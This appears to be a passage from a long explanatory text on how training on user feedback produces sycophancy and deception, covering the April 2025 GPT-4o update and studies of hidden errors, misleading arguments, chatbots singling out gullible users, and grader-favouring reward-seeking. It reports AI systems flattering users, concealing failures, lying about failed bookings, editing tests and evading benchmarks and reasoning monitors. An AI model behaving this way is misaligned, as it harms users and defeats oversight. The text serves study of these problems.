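Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from information about the user. They gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, placed directly before a message written for that character. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect.

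The models were not being trained during this test, so the extra agreement came from tendencies they already had. A model can use a profile to infer what a user would like to hear. Personalisation is therefore also a concern when training on feedback, because a model that can tell users apart can learn to behave differently with the persuadable ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users lavishly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

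OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

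A small calculation shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 2 points on the other signals. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Now let each of three changes move 10 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to the others. Any one change cuts the lead to 0.4, and any two cut it to 0.1. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, and training begins to favour it. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

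OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says that each change may have played a part. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers in their ratings. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post establishes how much the thumbs reward contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the model with a version trained in the same way but without the reward, and OpenAI has described no such comparison.

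The update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

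The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Either way, the company gave the numbers more weight than the testers' judgment.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so flattery could win this test just as goodbyes could win a test that measured hearts. Yet vocal users complained as soon as the update was public. They may have been different people from those who had liked it in the test. Flattery is also easier to recognise as a pattern than in a single answer, and users soon found that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too.

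OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version OpenAI restored. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a fault has developed over several updates, undoing only the latest one may leave part of it in place.

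OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. It can now block a release over behaviour problems, including problems with personality or deception, based on testers' opinions, even when the A/B test looks good. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some updates first with users who volunteer. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

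OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help if people tire of flattery, but it could backfire if they get used to it, just as the longer test favoured the writing assistant's stock phrases.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. When it released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, the way the model bonded with users, by mirroring and encouraging them,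 seems to have made it both popular and potentially harmful.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The GPT-4o episode suggests that users like flattery but offers little evidence of how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon measured both in experiments on personal advice, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case.

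In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team had made one version of the chatbot sycophantic and the other not. The table compares people who got the sycophantic response with those who got the critical one.

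| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read critical responses, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI system. Sycophantic responses mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

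People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic responses. They rated these responses about 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

In the live chat, the sycophantic chatbot's quality ratings averaged 0.46 points higher than the other chatbot's on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Agreeing answers had almost exactly the same advantage in the invented best-of-N example, where choosing among 16 answers doubled the rate of agreement. The comparison is loose because each participant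 rated only one chatbot, but it suggests that a preference of this size is large enough to matter in training.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition in their experiments because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the sycophantic responses hardened people's views and how much the critical ones softened them. After a single session, participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they later did.

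Neither problem removes the incentive. A company choosing between the two chatbots only by ratings, trust or intentions to return would pick the sycophantic one. But the experiments don't show that ratings made the 11 commercial models sycophantic. All of them were finished products, and they may have learned sycophancy from their training text, as models probably do with dark patterns. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they did not compare versions trained with and without user feedback.

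### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Records of real use cover far more people than an experiment can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. It assessed "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A small model screened out conversations where this risk was plainly irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

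| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across several areas of life |

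The most common severe problem was reality distortion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development. Claude most often distorted users' picture of reality through sycophantic validation rather than by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, it answered increasingly elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

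These figures are rough. More than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that always chose "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. The grades also describe a risk, because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and they probably missed others.

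To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was smaller than average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't their own. The researchers' explanation is that these signs often include regret, whereas people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. Thumbs ratings can therefore penalise only the harm that users notice.

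The ratings don't show that people liked these conversations because of the distortion. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for something else. There was also no alternative answer to compare. Someone who asked for a ready-made message to her boyfriend might have been just as pleased if Claude had first asked what she wanted to tell him. And people choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may not be typical. The researchers found the same pattern within different subjects, which makes it unlikely that popular topics explain it. But a controlled comparison would require giving similar users different answers to the same request.

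Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons between answers) would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N selection to pick the answers that scored highest on Anthropic's preference model, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for a high score did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

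A reward model can therefore be less biased than raw thumbs ratings appear to be, at least on these artificial prompts. But this one did not protect reliably against the bias either. If a company added a thumbs reward to such a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the model would do little on these prompts to counteract even a slight preference among users for being told what they want to hear.

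## Hiding failures and singling out persuadable users

Flattery can win a good rating even from users who see everything a system has done, but users often see much less. A coding agent may run dozens of commands while showing only a one-line status message, and people press thumbs up on ChatGPT answers that draw on web pages they never opened. Their ratings depend on what the interface shows them, so a system that influences the display can raise its score by hiding its failures.

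### An empty log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem as partial observability, in which the system acts on the full state of the world but the person rating it sees only part of that state. In one example, an agent is setting up a computer, and the rater reads the log. After installing the graphics drivers, the agent can skip CUDA (Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics cards), install it normally, or install it with a setting that discards error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same with either setting. If it fails, the normal setting leaves an error message in the log, while the other leaves the same log as skipping CUDA.

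Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 6 points to the user. A failure is worth −4 if she sees the error and −6 if she doesn't, because she will run into it later at a worse moment. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the rater finds nothing about CUDA in the log, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the job, so she values that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

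| Action | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install normally | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Install and discard errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 |

Training on her ratings therefore teaches the agent to discard errors. To prevent this, she would have to suspect that more than two thirds of empty logs hide a failure. If she knew that the agent always discards errors, she would recognise every empty log as a failure, and discarding errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings. But users seldom know what the latest version of a product does behind the display. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts.

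The general definitions compare two totals. Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) the total that the rater expects after seeing only what the interface shows. The rater's overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Write J(π), J_obs(π), Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these four quantities under policy π. Lang and colleagues then define two faults that a policy can have in comparison with a reference policy π_ref:

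- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the policy more, and it looks better to them. In symbols, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the policy less, but it does worse in truth. In symbols, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

They prove that if the same events always produce the same display, training on ratings leads to at least one of these faults whenever it picks the wrong policy. More exactly, take a policy that is optimal according to the ratings but not in truth, and compare it with one that is optimal in truth but not according to the ratings. The definitions imply that

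J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The policy that the ratings favour looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the favoured policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the CUDA example, the left side is 2.7 for discarding errors and 0 for installing normally, and overestimation accounts for the whole difference.

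Overjustification occurs instead when the rater is suspicious. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful software installation produces no message. A rater who assumes the agent skipped the installation marks it down, so the agent learns to turn on a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace hidden errors with tedious reports.

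Developers could instead account for the rater's limited view in training by modelling what she believes when she sees each display. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong action. Their method chose the right action in three, though they think one of those was luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation of CUDA looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The ratings therefore give only an average of the values of installing with and without hidden errors, and no learning method can work out from them how much the user minds the hiding. Real users would be even harder to model, because they hold different beliefs and nobody knows exactly what those are.

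### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

A user can also miss a visible failure if she doesn't have enough time to check the output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by having real people judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

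The training rewards were meant to approximate the judgment of an evaluator with little time. A program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because students in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on choices from Chatbot Arena.

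| Training reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but hardly more of the outputs were correct. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on each question and spent slightly longer than before on each program (558 seconds against 540).

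The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped arguing for one answer and then the other. The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. A detector that uses a model's internal activations did little better than chance at spotting the wrong programs, although the same kind of detector is almost perfect on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write bad code.

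The most thorough criticism is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of answering correctly. The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

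They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or the older prompts as well as the missing text.

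Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were incomplete and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun the training without it. They retrained only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

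The evaluators' mistakes were real, whatever led the model to argue so persuasively. The criticism undermines the claim that standard training has this effect, but leaves the narrower finding that training makes a model persuasive when it can't do the task and the grader can't check the answer. Users often can't check the answer either, for instance when they ask for a summary of a report they haven't read. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support from other tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

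### Training on simulated thumbs

The model in these experiments had no information about its evaluators. A deployed chatbot gets its ratings from the person it is talking to, and it may have a lot of information about her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users.

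They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations and the simulated users rated them. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each conversation, whereas standard RLHF compares two answers to the same message. The next round used the updated chatbot, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and began from 128,000 situations that another model had written for four settings.

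| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The impression that a booking had gone through | To report success after the booking had failed |
| Advice | A good experience after the user tried something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
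| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot was already rather sycophantic about politics and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. Its safety training discouraged most of the replies that now earned the highest ratings, and KTO could find them only through random variation. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

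The booking setting is the closest to the installation example. A user asks for a flight, the chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate the chatbot badly if it mentions the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ignore the error and ask for more details. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Lang and colleagues' theory leaves out systems that tell the user how things went, but here the user had only the chatbot's report to rely on. A user who was told the booking had succeeded would discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the chatbot.

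### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. This assumption is fair for the booking setting, since no user can see the failed call. It is much less plausible for therapy, because many people would thank a chatbot for talking them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy runs with a mix of gameable users, who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback, and users who rewarded sound advice.

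Each conversation included a short description of the user. These descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving almost everyone else proper advice. Williams and colleagues also showed the chatbot two users with nearly identical stories but different characters, and it encouraged one and cautioned the other. The chatbot also learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions distinguished them by something other than gullibility.

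It may seem odd that 98% of users can't outvote 2%. Suppose that a good rating counts +1 and a bad one −1.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encouragement for gameable users, sound advice for the rest | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1 |

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, the majority's ratings determine its replies and everyone gets sound advice. Once it can, those ratings apply only to the replies the majority receives, so the chatbot can encourage the minority and gain the last 0.04 without lowering the majority's ratings.

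For the same reason, Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to game than paid annotators. An annotator usually rates answers to somebody else's message, so the model has no information about her and can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share on average. The exception is an annotator who holds the conversation herself, because her messages reveal something about her. A deployed chatbot can have far more information about its user. This includes user profiles like the ones that made finished models more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, and anything that a memory feature carries over from earlier conversations.

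Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. This chatbot had been trained with 10% of users gameable and without any written reasoning. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, the term for people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They don't treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply. The result suggests that someone who monitored the reasoning for signs of malice would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

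Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small Llama model. This happened even though Williams and colleagues had spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma-2.

### Why standard tests missed it

Developers usually check a new model on public benchmarks. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the chatbots they had trained. The scores often changed very little, even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

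Benchmarks miss this behaviour partly because their prompts lack the clue that triggers it. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. The benchmarks also measure the wrong thing. A chatbot can stay warm and polite while encouraging a lonely user to start drinking again, so a test for abusive language would miss the harm.

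Reading transcripts works better, but it takes a lot of them. If the chatbot misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random sample of 20 conversations has a 67% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 100 still has a 13% chance. The reader must also recognise the harm. AI judges could recognise it in the therapy and politics settings, where the harm was blatant, but they often missed it in booking and advice. Outsiders can't do this check, because only the company has conversations from the population it trained the model on.

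*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation more directly. In its experiments, people in the US, the UK and India interact with a model on questions of public policy, finance and health. Researchers record how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs and their decisions, some of which have real stakes. This could detect gentle manipulation that a toxicity score would miss. But a model that targets 2% of people could still pass if few participants were persuadable, or if nothing those participants wrote revealed that they were.

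### Partial fixes

One of two remedies that Williams and colleagues tried during training was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to object to in any single conversation. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from borderline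 replies that passed the filter and went on to produce worse ones that the filter would have caught.

### Simulated users and short conversations

No real person rated any of these conversations, and the researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users liked. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general, and that the advice setting is especially unrealistic. They argue mainly that the results matter even if only a small minority of users gives such feedback, because the chatbot singled out gameable users when they were only 2% of the population, and the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. They add that an experiment on real users would be costly and might be unethical, and they cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence of a milder effect in real people.

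That last point is much weaker now, because Carroll, who helped lead this study, later co-wrote the criticism of Wen and colleagues. Carroll and the other critics accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, and the GPT-4o update fits that description. Sharma and colleagues also found that real users gave Claude a larger share of thumbs-up in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

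The main reply holds only if the clues are strong enough. With ratings of +1 and −1, encouraging a harmful wish has a positive expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to reward it. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to bring the probability up to 50%. A description written to suggest gullibility can easily be that strong. A single message from a real user usually won't be, but months of remembered conversations might. Real people are also less consistent than simulated ones, and targeting a user who sometimes punishes encouragement yields less reward. The experiment shows what a model learns to do when it can identify gameable users, but not how many such users a real product has or how easily a model could recognise them.

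Williams and colleagues expected longer horizons to increase harm, but they found no significant increase when they compared horizons of up to ten steps with horizons of one or two. Training was unstable at the longer horizons, and they attribute the result to their method rather than to long horizons being safe. The therapy results show that a short horizon offers little protection, since the chatbot learned to target users from conversations in which it gave a single reply.

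### Siding with the grader

A chatbot can learn to target users just by associating certain descriptions with certain replies, without representing the fact that it is being rated. A more capable model might learn a more general strategy: work out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards and do that, whatever users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests whether training increases it.

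Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that serves users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Researchers could describe a conflict between the two in the prompt, but capable models may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed, by training them further on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, style guides and memos. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

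gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. Subtracting removes any general tendency to use comprehensions. Both preferences have to appear in the documents, because a model that learned only the grader's might act as if users shared it.

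The researchers applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three choices of style, the average gap between the grader and users widened in the grader's favour as training went on, as did the gaps between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and between the grader and a fictional EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others.

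In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task. In the documents, the grader rewards completed tasks, while OpenAI's leadership rewards honesty.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
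| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The gap between grader and users on list comprehensions was 83 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 29 in the unmodified model. It was 7 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 0 in the unmodified version.

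The change over training is more trustworthy than the size of any single gap. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, but the method still measured a slight lean towards the grader on three of four sets of tests. They attribute this to weak training, but the method may also understate loyalty to users. The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The "users" in the documents are also software developers in general, not the person who typed the request. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, does include an example of direct conflict between that person's request and the grader. A user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

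When a system learns from users through an interface, the user is usually also the grader. A reward-seeking chatbot would pursue a user's thumbs-up even when that went against the user's interests, a conflict these experiments didn't include. The method could be adapted to test it, with one set of documents explaining that users give a thumbs-up to reassurance but are better served by frank criticism, and another explaining the reverse.

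## Changing users so that they are easier to please

Systems can use flattery, hidden errors and well-timed goodbyes to win favourable feedback from users as they are. A system could also change its users so that their later feedback is easier to win. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for expecting this in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the solution for a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just show people what they already like to click on, because it is easier to supply predictable users with things they will click. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) called the claim bold and surprising, and asked members of an online forum what evidence supports it.

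A system may never learn to make users easier to please, even where doing so would increase its reward. And if an interface does change people, the change may be a side effect that doesn't increase the system's reward.

### Incentives that a learner may miss

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training leads a system to make its users easier to please. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs, including its users, caused by the system's own outputs. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers are interested in, or by changing who its readers are, such as by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Such a shift isn't always bad, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

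Krueger and colleagues use four words for a learner's incentives:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance.
- It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- Otherwise it is hidden from that learner.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If a recommender can predict sports fans' clicks more easily than those of readers with broad tastes, it has an incentive to drive the second group away. This incentive stays hidden if training rewards the recommender only for predicting the current click, because losing a hard-to-predict reader improves only later predictions. A training method that compares accuracy over months could reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, because it may be too hard to learn which articles drive people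 away.

A designer can use Everitt and colleagues' diagrams to see which incentives may be present. Whether a learner acts on an incentive also depends on the training method, and Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test this. At each step, the learner either defects or cooperates (terms from the prisoner's dilemma), and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
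|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more now than cooperating would, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. So a learner that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is like giving up a click today to change a reader so that they click more tomorrow. The test therefore counts cooperating as the unwanted behaviour, and a learner passes by defecting.

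If the learner multiplies the next reward by γ, cooperating changes its total by γ − 1/2, which is a gain only when γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so their learners were myopic, counting only the present reward. The ones trained by a plain policy gradient method almost always passed.

### Selection among many learners

They then trained the same kind of learner in groups of 10, 100 or 1,000, using population-based training. Every few steps, this method replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, yet in large populations with frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated.

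An example with five learners shows why. All five cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting and earns 1/2. Selection then replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because its previous defection now lowers its payoff. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace defectors with cooperators. No learner looks ahead, but those that survive are the ones whose past behaviour left them in a good position.

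The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner training alone. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that follows each action. An agent that rarely switches actions mostly averages the rewards for cooperating after it had cooperated (0) and defecting after it had defected (−1/2), so cooperation can look at least as good. When Krueger and colleagues gave the agents a starting memory and a starting state that favoured cooperation, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without these starting conditions, the agents always learned to defect.

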